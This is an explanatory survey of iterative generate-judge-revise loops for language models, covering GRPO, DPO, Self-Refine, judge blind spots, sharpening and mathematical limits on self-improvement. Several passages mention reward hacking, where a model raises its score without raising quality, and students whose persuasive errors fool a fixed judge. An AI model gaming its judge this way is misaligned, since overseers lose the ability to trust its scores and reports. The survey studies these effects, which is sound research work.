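# Iterative search over thoughts and prompts in language models: gains, limits and the amplification of errors

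## How the loop of generating, judging and revising works

Iterative search over thoughts and prompts is a family of methods for improving a language model's output. The model makes several attempts at a task and something scores them. The system then revises the best attempts, rewrites the instructions behind them, or trains the model on them, and starts again. Interest has grown quickly. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. Of these, 74% came from 2026, though the search favoured recent work.

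### Models, prompts and thoughts

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again until the output is complete. This picking is called sampling, and because it is random, the same model can give different outputs to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how random the picking is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, while at 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. The loop depends on this variation because it needs different attempts to choose between. The probabilities come from the network's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model is in use.

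The prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers. It contains the user's question and any standing instructions from the developer, which are called the system prompt. Many current models then write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a thought or chain of thought, before the response meant for the user. One complete attempt, thought and response together, is called a rollout.

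Separating thought from response lets a judge score one and ignore the other. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of training a reasoning model, the helpfulness judge scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness judge scored the whole output, including the thought.

### One question through one round

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used a word problem to show what happens when a model samples several thoughts for one question. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. The right answer for her daily earnings is 18 dollars, from the nine eggs left over.

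Suppose the model writes eight thoughts. Two subtract the eggs used for breakfast and muffins, multiply the remaining nine by the price and answer 18. A third reaches 18 by luck, leaving out the price and doubling the nine on the grounds that ducks lay twice a day. Four leave out the muffins and answer 26. The last stops at nine without multiplying. These outcomes are invented, but the group size is realistic. Training runs used eight rollouts per prompt in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), sixteen in *DeepSeek-R1* and sixty-four in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper on mathematical reasoning.

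A program then compares each final answer with a stored "18" and gives 1 to three of the thoughts, including the lucky one, and 0 to the other five. Without a stored answer, the system could take a vote on the final answer, as Wang and colleagues proposed. They hypothesized that correct reasoning tends to agree on a final answer more than incorrect reasoning does. That is often true, but here four thoughts share the same omission, so 26 beats 18 by four votes to three.

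Some systems also revise their drafts. *Self-Refine* (2023) introduced the basic method, which uses three prompts to have one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it in light of the criticism, repeating the last two steps until a stopping condition is met. If a draft ends in 26 because it leaves out the four eggs in the muffins, a good criticism would point to them and the rewrite would come to 18. A bad criticism could also lead the model to change a correct answer of 18 to 26.

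The system can also use the scores to update the model's weights. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. The average is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each thought that ended in 18 gets an adjusted value of (1 − 0.375)/0.48, or about +1.29, and each of the others gets about −0.77. Training makes the tokens in thoughts with positive values a little more likely and those in thoughts with negative values a little less likely. Every token in a thought gets the same adjusted value, so training reinforces the remark about ducks laying twice a day along with the correct subtraction. In the next round the model samples eight new thoughts, and probably more of them end in 18.

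If a language model that also leaves out the muffins replaces the answer key, it approves the four thoughts that ended in 26 and rejects the rest. The same formula then gives +1 to each approved thought and −1 to each of the others, so training pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and nothing in the update reveals the mistake.

### Where the improvement stays

Self-refinement improves only the answer being revised. The user gets the corrected answer of 18, but the model's weights and instructions don't change, so the model may answer 26 the next time it is asked the same question.

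Prompt search stores what it finds in a reusable prompt. The system tries different wordings of the instructions on a batch of problems, keeps the ones that score best and revises them. One successful instruction might be "list everything that leaves the total before you multiply", which would then apply to every later question. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) group prompts with the memory, tools and control logic around a model, and describe changes to this scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model itself. A developer can also see what changed by reading the prompt, which isn't possible with a model's weights.

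Training the model on the outputs judged best stores the improvement in its weights. Ren and colleagues describe this method as slower but more stable, with gains that spread across tasks. But an update meant for egg problems can also change answers to questions that nobody thought to test.

The three routes also differ in how long an error lasts. A bad revision disappears when the conversation ends, and a developer who notices a bad weight update can restore the previous version. Chen and colleagues worry more about shared, persistent material such as libraries of reusable instructions, where a corrupted entry can pass from one system to another.

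### What does the judging

A judge is anything that scores an output. The simplest is an answer key, a stored list of correct answers. Matching an output against a key takes little compute and is fairly reliable, but it works only for questions that someone has already answered, and it usually checks only the final answer.

An exact checker tests an output by applying rules. For example, a proof checker goes through every step of a formal proof, a test suite runs a program, and the rules of chess determine who won. An exact checker can confirm a new result because nobody needs to know the answer in advance. But it checks only what its rules cover, so a program that passes every test may still fail on an input the tests left out.

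Essays, medical advice and ordinary conversation usually have no answer key or rule to check them against, so developers use a learned judge, a language model or reward model that scores outputs and can be wrong. Some learned judges are given the correct answer, while others are reference-free and rely on what they learned in training. A learned judge's random mistakes tend to average out over many examples, but mistakes from a blind spot, a kind of case it repeatedly misjudges in the same way, do not.

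Developers usually combine rule-based checks with learned judges. *DeepSeek-R1* used answer matching and test cases for mathematics, code and logic. It avoided learned judges for those tasks because the team had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality does not. *Ministral 3* (2026), which covers a family of small models from the French company Mistral, describes two stages of training. The first uses questions with known answers. In the second, a language model scores each rollout against a rubric, and the reward is the fraction of items satisfied. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the learned judge decides whether a response to a health question meets each criterion, and some criteria have negative weights, so meeting them lowers the score.

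*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the model in training as the judge on tasks that are hard to check, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. According to the company, this takes only a small set of human annotations. However, the same gap in the model's knowledge can affect both its answer and its judgement of that answer. The report also describes a safer method for formal mathematics. The model drafts informal solutions and filters them with its own judgement, and the remaining solutions guide an agent that writes formal proofs. Only proofs that pass a strict checker count, so a misjudged draft wastes effort but cannot yield a false theorem.

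### How a score changes the weights

The most direct way to update the model is to fine-tune it on accepted outputs. The three thoughts that ended in 18 become training examples, and the other five are discarded. STaR, an early and influential method for training a model on its own reasoning, works this way. *DeepSeekMath* points out that this method never penalises wrong answers and reinforces all right answers equally. The paper also compares two sources of samples on a small model. Training on fresh samples from the current model did about as well at first as training on samples from the starting model, and clearly better later, once the two models had diverged.

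Preference optimisation learns from pairs, a better output and a worse one for the same prompt. The eight egg thoughts allow up to fifteen such pairs (three right times five wrong). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on pairs without building a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, first works out how much likelier each output has become since training began:

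$$g(y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{now}}(y)}{p_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

Here $p_{\text{now}}(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $y$ for this prompt, and $p_{\text{start}}(y)$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. Training then minimises the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(\text{better}) - g(\text{worse})\,]\big)$$

The loss falls as the better output becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how close the model stays to its starting point. Training gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

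In the original method, the pairs came from human preferences over a fixed set of outputs. In the loop, a judge supplies the preferences, and the system can generate new pairs every round. Thought Preference Optimization, for example, applies this loop to thoughts, but its judge scores only the responses. A pair records only which output is better, even if both are poor.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. It makes an output likelier in proportion to how far the score beat expectations, and less likely if the score fell short. Something has to supply the expectation. An older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict it. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, uses the other attempts at the same question:

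$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\bar r$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $A_i$, the advantage, sets whether training makes the attempt more or less likely, and by how much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dropping the second network saves memory, and that GRPO often draws many more samples per prompt because a score is meaningful only relative to the others for the same prompt. The full method also caps how much a single update can gain from changing an output's probability, and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

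With this formula, if only one of eight attempts is right, it gets about +2.65. If seven are right, each gets only +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. That is one reason to filter out very easy and very hard problems, as *Ministral 3* did.

In the *DeepSeekMath* comparison, GRPO beat fine-tuning on accepted outputs. GRPO used graded scores from a reward model and could also penalise outputs, so the comparison does not show how much each advantage contributed. GRPO did better still when each step of the reasoning was scored, rather than only the end, which is encouraging for cases like the lucky duck thought.

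A training pipeline may use several of these updates in turn. *DeepSeek-R1* began with fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on filtered outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* trained more than ten specialist models with GRPO, then trained one final model to match their output probabilities, a step called distillation.

### Older relatives

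Game-playing programs were improved by slow search, then trained to play that well quickly, before there were language models that reason. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, applied this method, which they called expert iteration, to the board game Hex. A tree search explores thousands of continuations before each move, a neural network learns to predict the search's choices, and the network then guides the next search towards promising moves. Search with the network's help won 97% of games against plain search, though it ran at about half the speed. Plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% against the original. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used a similar loop in AlphaZero, which started from random play with only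 the rules and reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. Both systems could judge results perfectly from the rules of the game. For tasks without such a judge, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which is the distillation step in "iterated amplification and distillation". The method learned five toy tasks almost as fast as training on correct answers did, but a hand-written program stood in for the person, so the experiment didn't test whether people can split up real problems this way.

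### What remains open

Most uses of language models fall somewhere between Go and that last case, and a loop that worked so well with perfect rules may not work with a judge that makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that strong gains follow strong outside signals, such as proof checkers, and that a model's unaided opinion of its own work is the weakest signal. Theorists describe part of this using the generation-verification gap, which is roughly how much a model's outputs improve when it filters them by its own judgement. Even a real gain may be only sharpening, in which the model more often gives an answer it could already give sometimes.

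Errors can build up over repeated rounds. A single update barely strengthens the thought about ducks laying twice a day. But the tenth round samples from a model shaped by nine earlier rounds, and the judge may have approved the same bad step in each of them. Whether such errors fade or accumulate depends on what kinds of mistakes the judge makes and whether anything outside the loop corrects the judge.

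The hardest question is whether a model can become better than its judge. AlphaZero could become superhuman at chess because the rules score games accurately at any level of play. A learned judge is not guaranteed to do so. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, ask how models can keep improving once they match their supervisors. A model trained on a judge's verdicts might inherit the judge's mistakes, or it might learn the pattern behind the good verdicts and avoid some of those mistakes.

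## Mathematical models of when the loop improves and where it stops

The simplest model of the loop needs three numbers. Let $p$ be the share of a model's outputs that are right, $a$ the chance that the judge accepts a right output, and $b$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted outputs that are right is then

$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Suppose 40% of a model's outputs are right ($p = 0.4$), and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones ($a = 0.9$) and 20% of the wrong ones ($b = 0.2$). Out of 100 outputs, the judge accepts 36 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted outputs are right. If training on these outputs makes the model match their accuracy, the next round starts at 75%, and filtering with the same judge raises it to 93%. A third round raises it to 98%.

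The pattern is easier to see in odds, the number of right outputs per wrong one. Each round multiplies the odds by $a/b$, which is 4.5 here, so they go from 2:3 to 3:1 to 13.5:1. By this arithmetic, even a very poor judge is good enough if the loop runs for enough rounds. A judge that accepts 55% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by only 1.1 per round, but it would still take the model from 40% right to 90% in 28 rounds.

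That result is unrealistic because the formula makes two unstated assumptions. First, it pools the outputs from all questions. If the model always gets 40 questions right and always misses the other 60, 75% of the accepted answers are still right, but the model has nothing to learn from them because no question has both right and wrong attempts. Second, the formula treats the judge's mistakes as random, so a wrong answer accepted in one round again has an 80% chance of being rejected in the next.

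### What a blind spot does to the arithmetic

The loop stops improving when the judge misses the same errors every round. For example, 100 samples might include 40 right answers, 45 wrong answers the judge can detect, and 15 it never detects. If the judge is otherwise perfect, it accepts 55 answers, of which 40 (73%) are right. The share of undetected errors rises from 15% of the samples to 27% of the accepted answers. A second round changes nothing, because the judge accepts the same 55 answers again.

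After one round, this looks just like random error. The judge accepted every right answer and 15 of the 60 wrong ones, so $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, and the formula correctly gives 73%. For the second round, the formula gives 91%, but the true figure stays at 73%. Measuring a judge's error rates once is therefore not enough to predict how much repeated rounds will help.

The problem gets worse if the judge also rejects a few right answers. The last two columns of this table combine the blind spot with the acceptance rates from the opening example (0.9 for right answers and 0.2 for detectable errors).

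| Rounds completed | Right, random errors only | Right, blind spot but otherwise perfect judge | Right, blind spot and random errors | Share of those outputs the judge would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 73% | 60% | 82% |
| 2 | 93% | 73% | 66% | 90% |
| 3 | 98% | 73% | 65% | 93% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 73% | 61% | 94% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 48% | 95% |

When both kinds of error are present, accuracy peaks after two rounds and then falls, because each round discards a tenth of the right answers but none of the blind-spot errors. The judge's approval rate keeps rising throughout, so a developer who tracked only that rate would miss the decline.

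Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured a judge's blind spot as the share of a student model's wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judge saw the problem and the student's reasoning but not the correct answer. With GPT-4o-mini judging grade-school word problems, the rate rose from 12% for a student with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion, as better students made subtler mistakes, then levelled off within the margin of error. On harder problems with a fixed student, stronger judges cut the rate from 42% to between 5% and 9%, but one of them, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

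These figures are values of $b$ from a single pass. They don't separate mistakes the judge would repeat from mistakes it would catch next time, so they aren't enough to work out where the loop stops.

Rajput and colleagues also model what happens over many rounds when a stronger model replaces each rejected answer and the student trains on the replacements. If the blind spot never shrinks, the error rate that users see settles at the student's initial error rate times the blind-spot rate. In the 100-sample example that is 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%. Filtering alone would give 27%, because it removes rejected answers without replacing them.

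In their model the blind spot can also shrink by spillover, when training on detectable errors also fixes some undetectable ones. They estimated this effect in a simulation where the student was a simple ten-way classifier. Users saw an error rate of 33% with no learning. The rate fell to 25% with training on the replacements, but only to 30% when the student's accepted outputs also went back into training. A perfect judge brought it to zero. Spillover was large, but the judge's blind spot still set a floor on the error rate. In their runs with real language models the training made the students worse, so nobody has yet seen that floor outside the simulation.

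### The judge as a hidden solver

A judge with an answer key gets $a$ and $b$ from the key. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose in *Competence, Not Accuracy* that a reference-free judge must in effect solve the question itself, working out a hidden answer and approving whatever matches it.

Let $c$ be the chance that the judge's hidden answer is right and $k$ the number of possible answers. The judge accepts a right output whenever its hidden answer is right, so $a = c$. It accepts a wrong output only if its hidden answer is the same wrong answer. If its errors spread evenly over the $k-1$ wrong answers, then $b = (1-c)/(k-1)$.

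A standard measure of how well a judge separates right from wrong is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. For a yes-or-no judge the AUC is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b)$, and substituting gives

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck - 1}{2(k-1)}$$

The AUC exceeds 0.5 only when $c > 1/k$, meaning the judge solves the questions better than by guessing. With $c = 0.6$ and four options, $a$ is 0.6, $b$ is about 0.133 and the AUC is 0.73. The ratio $a/b$ is again 4.5, so this judge also raises the share of correct answers from 40% overall to 75% among those it accepts, although it rejects two fifths of the correct answers.

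The result of the second round depends on whether the judge reaches the same hidden answer to a question each time. If it does, it accepts only outputs that match that answer. A student that learns the accepted answer to each question therefore ends up with the judge's answers, 60% of which are right. The accepted outputs were 75% right only because the judge accepted more outputs on questions it could solve. In this case, a student that started at 70% would also end up at 60%, which is worse than where it began.

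The judge is even less useful when it shares the student's errors. If $m$ is the chance that the hidden answer matches a given wrong output, the AUC becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c - m)$. If every mistake the judge makes coincides with the student's, $m$ is 0.4 instead of 0.133, the AUC drops to 0.6, and one round raises the share of correct outputs in the pile from 40% to only 50%. Models trained on similar text probably share many mistakes, so Chen and colleagues treat their formula as an upper bound, and $c > 1/k$ as a necessary but not sufficient condition.

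The ceiling was tested during runs of a program that rewrites an instruction document for the model Claude Haiku. Judges scored the answers, but their scores did not influence the runs.

| Judge and task | Judge's own accuracy | Predicted ceiling on AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, research mathematics (5 options) | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Claude Sonnet, factual questions (free text) | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
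| Claude Haiku, factual questions (free text) | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Claude Sonnet, graduate science (4 options) | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| Claude Haiku, graduate science (4 options) | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

The last row exceeds the ceiling, and question difficulty may explain why. Easy questions get more right answers, so a judge that recognised easy questions without reading the answers would score above 0.5. Comparing only answers to the same question removes this effect, and on the factual questions it cut Sonnet's AUC from 0.855 to 0.735. The science test had only one answer per question, so this correction was not possible there. The ceiling held in all three comparisons free of this effect, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

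The measurements also show that a judge is easy to overrate. Sonnet's accuracy on the science questions was 84% when unfinished attempts were excluded and 63% when they counted as failures. Its accuracy was 55% on a newer set of similar questions, which it was less likely to have seen in training.

### Where checking is easier than solving

The usual reason for optimism about the loop is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one, and Chen and colleagues accept that it often is. A judge can notice wrong units, test one step of a proof, or compare an essay with a rubric without solving the problem. Their hidden-solver model leaves out this advantage and covers only questions with a single answer and no such aids.

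Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the intuition into a measurement. Let $J(f)$ be the average true quality of the outputs of model $f$, and let $f_g$ stand for the same outputs after filtering by judge $g$. The generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

In the opening example it is 0.75 − 0.40, or 0.35. A relative version divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement, which gives 0.35/0.60, or 0.58. Training can then deliver the gap, minus whatever it loses in copying the filtered outputs. (It can also deliver unrelated gains. In some of their runs, accuracy rose by more than the gap because the model had learned to put its answer in the required format.)

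Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses per question from models of several families and had each model judge its own. The smallest models had almost no positive gap on mathematics, even though they answered some questions correctly. When the judging prompt asked for reasoning before a score, the relative gap grew with pre-training compute. They conjecture that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap, though the amount differs between model families. The absolute gap showed no such trend. When one model judged another's responses, the gap grew with the judge's strength and shrank with the generator's, which fits the later finding that better students fool a fixed judge more often.

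When the loop was repeated, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The random-error formula also gives shrinking gains (35 points, then 18, then 5) as the model nears perfection, so this alone doesn't prove there was a blind spot. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, is a better clue. If the judge's errors were random, right answers would become more likely on every question and pass@k could only rise. Instead, it rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. Rare right answers were disappearing, probably because the model couldn't recognise them.

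How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends heavily on the task. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that solving large Sudoku puzzles takes far more work than checking the solutions. Yet even on small 4-by-4 puzzles, only the largest models in the study could check well enough to gain much from filtering their own answers. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 9% unaided and 26% after filtering, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. On trivia, the gain from filtering stayed below one percentage point at every size, and the team concluded that a model either knows a fact or doesn't.

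That conclusion now looks too strong. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight models on invented facts and found that they could recognise a fact before they could recall it. They also asked GPT-5.4 about basketball games from around 2013. It recalled 50% of the scores but accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. This gives an AUC of 0.84, above the hidden-solver formula's maximum of 0.75 for a judge that can recall half the answers. Each game supplied one true and one false score, so question difficulty can't explain the excess.

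The two findings may still be compatible. Davidson and colleagues wrote the false scores themselves, whereas in self-improvement the wrong answers come from the model, which presumably rates them as plausible. They did not test whether filtering a model's own answers would exploit the difference. They also found that training can create a blind spot. After they changed an invented fact and retrained the models, the models gave the new answer when asked but approved both the new and old answers.

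### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes a model's improvement by its own judgement as sharpening, which means shifting probability towards responses that the model already rates highly. The simplest rating is the probability the model gives to the whole response. This is easy to compute for any given response, but finding the most probable response is hard, because there are too many to check and sampling generates only one at a time. A model can therefore be capable of a good answer that it rarely produces.

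With this rating, reinforcement learning that penalises drift from the starting model has an exact solution:

$$p_{\text{sharp}}(y) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y)^{\,1 + 1/\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. At $\tau = 1$ the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. This sharpening helps only where the model's most probable response is also the right one. In the egg problem from the previous section, four of eight thoughts ended in 26, three in 18 and one in 9. If we treat each answer as a single response, squaring raises the wrong answer, 26, from 50% to 62% and lowers the right answer, 18, from 38% to 35%.

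Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per question and kept the most probable one. For many combinations of seven models and six tasks, this beat the usual method of picking the most likely token at each step. They also proved that sharpening a model by filtering its responses and fine-tuning on those kept works only if the starting model gives good responses enough probability. A response with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 5% chance of appearing among 50 samples. In theory, reinforcement learning can get around this limit by deliberately exploring unusual responses.

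### How fast the gains run out

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the whole course of training with two equations. Let $S$ be the model's average uncertainty about a response it samples, and $V$ its uncertainty about the best response after it has judged several. Lower is better for both. The difference $G = S - V$ drives the improvement:

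$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\alpha\kappa\,(G - G_\infty), \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = -\lambda\kappa\,(G - G_\infty)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set how fast each quantity improves, $\kappa$ sets the overall speed, and $G_\infty$ is the gap at which progress stops. If $\alpha > \lambda$, the gap closes exponentially and the model's uncertainty settles at

$$S_\infty = S_0 - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - \lambda}\,(G_0 - G_\infty)$$

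Suppose $S$ starts at 10, $V$ starts at 6 and the gap between them eventually closes. If judging never improves ($\lambda = 0$), the model ends at 6, where its judged responses began. If $V$ improves half as fast as $S$, both end at 2. The endpoint therefore depends heavily on whether the judge improves along with the model.

The equations fitted measurements over ten epochs of training well, with $R^2$ above 0.9. Accuracy rose too. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, went from 30% to 45% on the competition problems it trained on. But a flexible exponential curve will fit most quantities that fall smoothly and level off, and Sun and colleagues say they chose the equations to describe the behaviour and did not derive them from how networks learn. Small changes in the parameters can also shift the forecast limit considerably. In the example above, raising $\lambda$ from $0.5\alpha$ to $0.6\alpha$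 moves the endpoint from 2 to 0. A model can also become very sure of a wrong answer, so low uncertainty doesn't guarantee accuracy.

In one experiment, they tested how much outside help matters by replacing some of the model's chosen responses with ones from the stronger model DeepSeek-V3. Whether the new responses arrived early, late or evenly made little difference. Averaged over the three schedules, accuracy changed by −0.8 to +3.4 points compared with self-improvement alone.

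### Convergence to what the judge believes

A judge with fixed beliefs pulls the model towards those beliefs. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove this for linear regression, the problem of estimating the coefficients that relate inputs to an output. The model estimates the coefficients from real data, generates synthetic data from its estimate, lets a judge reject implausible points, and re-estimates from the rest. The judge accepts points that lie close enough to what its own coefficients, $\theta_c$, would give. After $t$ rounds the estimate $\hat\theta_t$ satisfies

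$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta_t - \theta_c\|^2 \;\le\; \rho^{2t}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta_0 - \theta_c\|^2 + \text{sampling noise}$$

with $\rho$ below 1. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the noise vanishes and the estimate converges to $\theta_c$. The true coefficients don't appear in the limit at all. A stricter judge gets the model there faster but doesn't change the destination.

A loop that pulls a model towards a judge's mistaken estimate can still improve the model for many rounds. Suppose the true slope of a line is 2.0, the judge's estimate is 2.3, and the model starts at 1.2 and closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the judge's estimate each round. After six rounds the model's estimate is 2.01, which is closer to the truth than the judge's. After ten it is 2.18, and it keeps drifting towards 2.3. A developer who could measure the true error would stop at round six, but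 one who sees only the judge's verdicts can't tell when to stop.

The filter can also produce early gains by removing random scatter, which is why a slightly biased judge can help a model that learned from little data. In Yi and colleagues' analysis, an unbiased judge leads the model to the truth, a mildly biased one helps until the gains level off or reverse, and a strongly biased one does harm.

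Their experiments go a little beyond regression. An image generator that started with 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds when its judge had learned from 60,000 real digits, and came close to a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker judges, it stalled early or got worse. A small language model that summarised news improved and then levelled off over 15 rounds. In that test, the judge compared each summary with a human-written reference, so the result is little evidence about learned judges that misjudge quality.

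### Can a closed loop add information?

There is a more general argument that a model can't teach itself anything. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, begin with pure imitation. If a new model trains on outputs from an old model with distribution $Q$, the average loss of a new distribution $R$ is

$$H(Q) + D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R)$$

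The first term, the entropy of $Q$, is fixed. The second measures the difference between $Q$ and $R$ and is zero only when $R = Q$. The best possible student therefore copies $Q$ exactly, and any improvement over $Q$ has to come from something else, such as the judge.

By the data-processing inequality, if a model computes something from its data using only its own randomness, the result can't contain more information about the outside world than the data did. A judge that is a copy of the model adds no data, so on this view the loop can't improve.

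The reply is that information can be present without being usable. Zenil and colleagues, who are sceptical of closed loops, give a neat example themselves. A list of $n$ positions contains a single 1, and a learner wants to know where it is. The full list settles the matter, but a learner that has inspected only $r$ positions has on average gained

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-r}{n}\log_2(n-r)$$

bits. For eight positions that is 0 bits at the start, 2 bits after four inspections and all 3 bits after seven. The list never changed, and the learner still knows more. Huang and colleagues make the same point about language models when they call sharpening a computational gain and not a statistical one.

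The reply works much better for reasoning than for facts. More search can reach a theorem that follows from axioms the model may already know, but it cannot reveal last night's basketball score. Even for reasoning, the inequality allows improvement without guaranteeing it. A judge still has to identify which of the model's new conclusions are right, and one with the same gaps as the model may choose badly.

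Proof checkers and the rules of chess supply outside information even if the model generates all the training data, so Zenil and colleagues don't count loops that use them as closed. They also show that a small share of outside data can be enough to correct the model. If 5% of each round's training distribution comes from a correct source and the rest from the current model, 36% of the original error remains after 20 rounds and 5% after 60. The error still tends to zero if the outside share shrinks slowly enough, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the share shrinks faster, as with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

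### Weights, selection and prompts

The same flawed judge can do different damage depending on what the loop changes. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares training the weights, selecting the best of $n$ outputs, and rewriting a prompt. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the old. For best-of-$n$ selection it is at most

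$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.2 for eight samples and 3.2 for 64. A divergence of $d$ can raise the judge's average overestimate by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$, where $M$ is the range of its errors on single outputs. For eight samples that is $0.78M$, too loose to be very reassuring.

Training can penalise the same divergence directly. Limits on prompt length or the number of edits don't control it, because one added line can completely change the model's behaviour.

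Prompts can move a model less far than training can, but whether this makes them safer depends on where the judge's errors lie. Wahi shows this with a toy example of five possible outputs. When the judge overrated rare bad outputs, selection raised true quality from 0.31 to 0.68 and then, with more samples, lowered it towards 0.10. The stand-in for a prompt couldn't reach those rare outputs as easily and finished at 0.60. When the judge overrated a common bad output, the prompt stand-in reached it easily and true quality fell to 0.04. The example didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how often either case occurs.

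### What the models assume away

The biggest omission is generalisation. Most of these calculations treat the student as a collection of separate answers, or as a curve with a few coefficients. But a language model that learns from 50 approved solutions to subtract all the used eggs may do the same on a problem where the judge would have approved a mistake. Rajput and colleagues tried to account for this with a spillover term, but they took its size from a simple classifier. If spillover is large in real language models, a student could end up better than its judge, and the hidden-solver calculation, in which a 70% student falls to 60%, would be wrong.

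The judge's blind spots are also fixed in these models, although real ones change. As a student learns to write more persuasively, the judge can start accepting mistakes it used to catch, which would make the blind-spot calculation too optimistic.

Most of the formulas treat outputs as either right or wrong, so they can't represent a right answer reached by bad reasoning, like the thought about ducks laying twice a day. Essays and advice don't even have a single right answer. Yi and colleagues concede that natural language may have no one true model for the loop to approach.

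## Experiments in which a model revises its answers without training

The most direct way to test a model's judgement is to let it revise its own answers while its weights stay fixed. Any gain must then come from the extra drafts and the criticism between them. Early experiments had conflicting results on whether revision helps, partly because some gave the model outside information while it revised.

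### Drafting, criticising and rewriting

*Self-Refine* introduced the basic cycle, in which a model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. The prompt for criticism includes examples that point to a particular phrase and propose a particular change. The model rewrites the draft with all earlier drafts and criticisms in its prompt, then criticises the new version. The cycle ends when the criticism contains a stop signal or the system reaches its limit of four rounds, and the latest draft becomes the output.

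In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time. After feedback that this is slow and a suggestion to use the formula $n(n+1)/2$, the model rewrites the program with the formula.

The gains were large on tasks that depend on taste or on meeting a list of requirements. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue responses to its first drafts 75% of the time, and the share of required concepts it included in a text rose from 15% to 45%. But its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models mostly failed to notice their mistakes in mathematics, and 94% of ChatGPT's criticisms amounted to "everything looks good". When an outside source identified the wrong answers, accuracy rose by more than five points.

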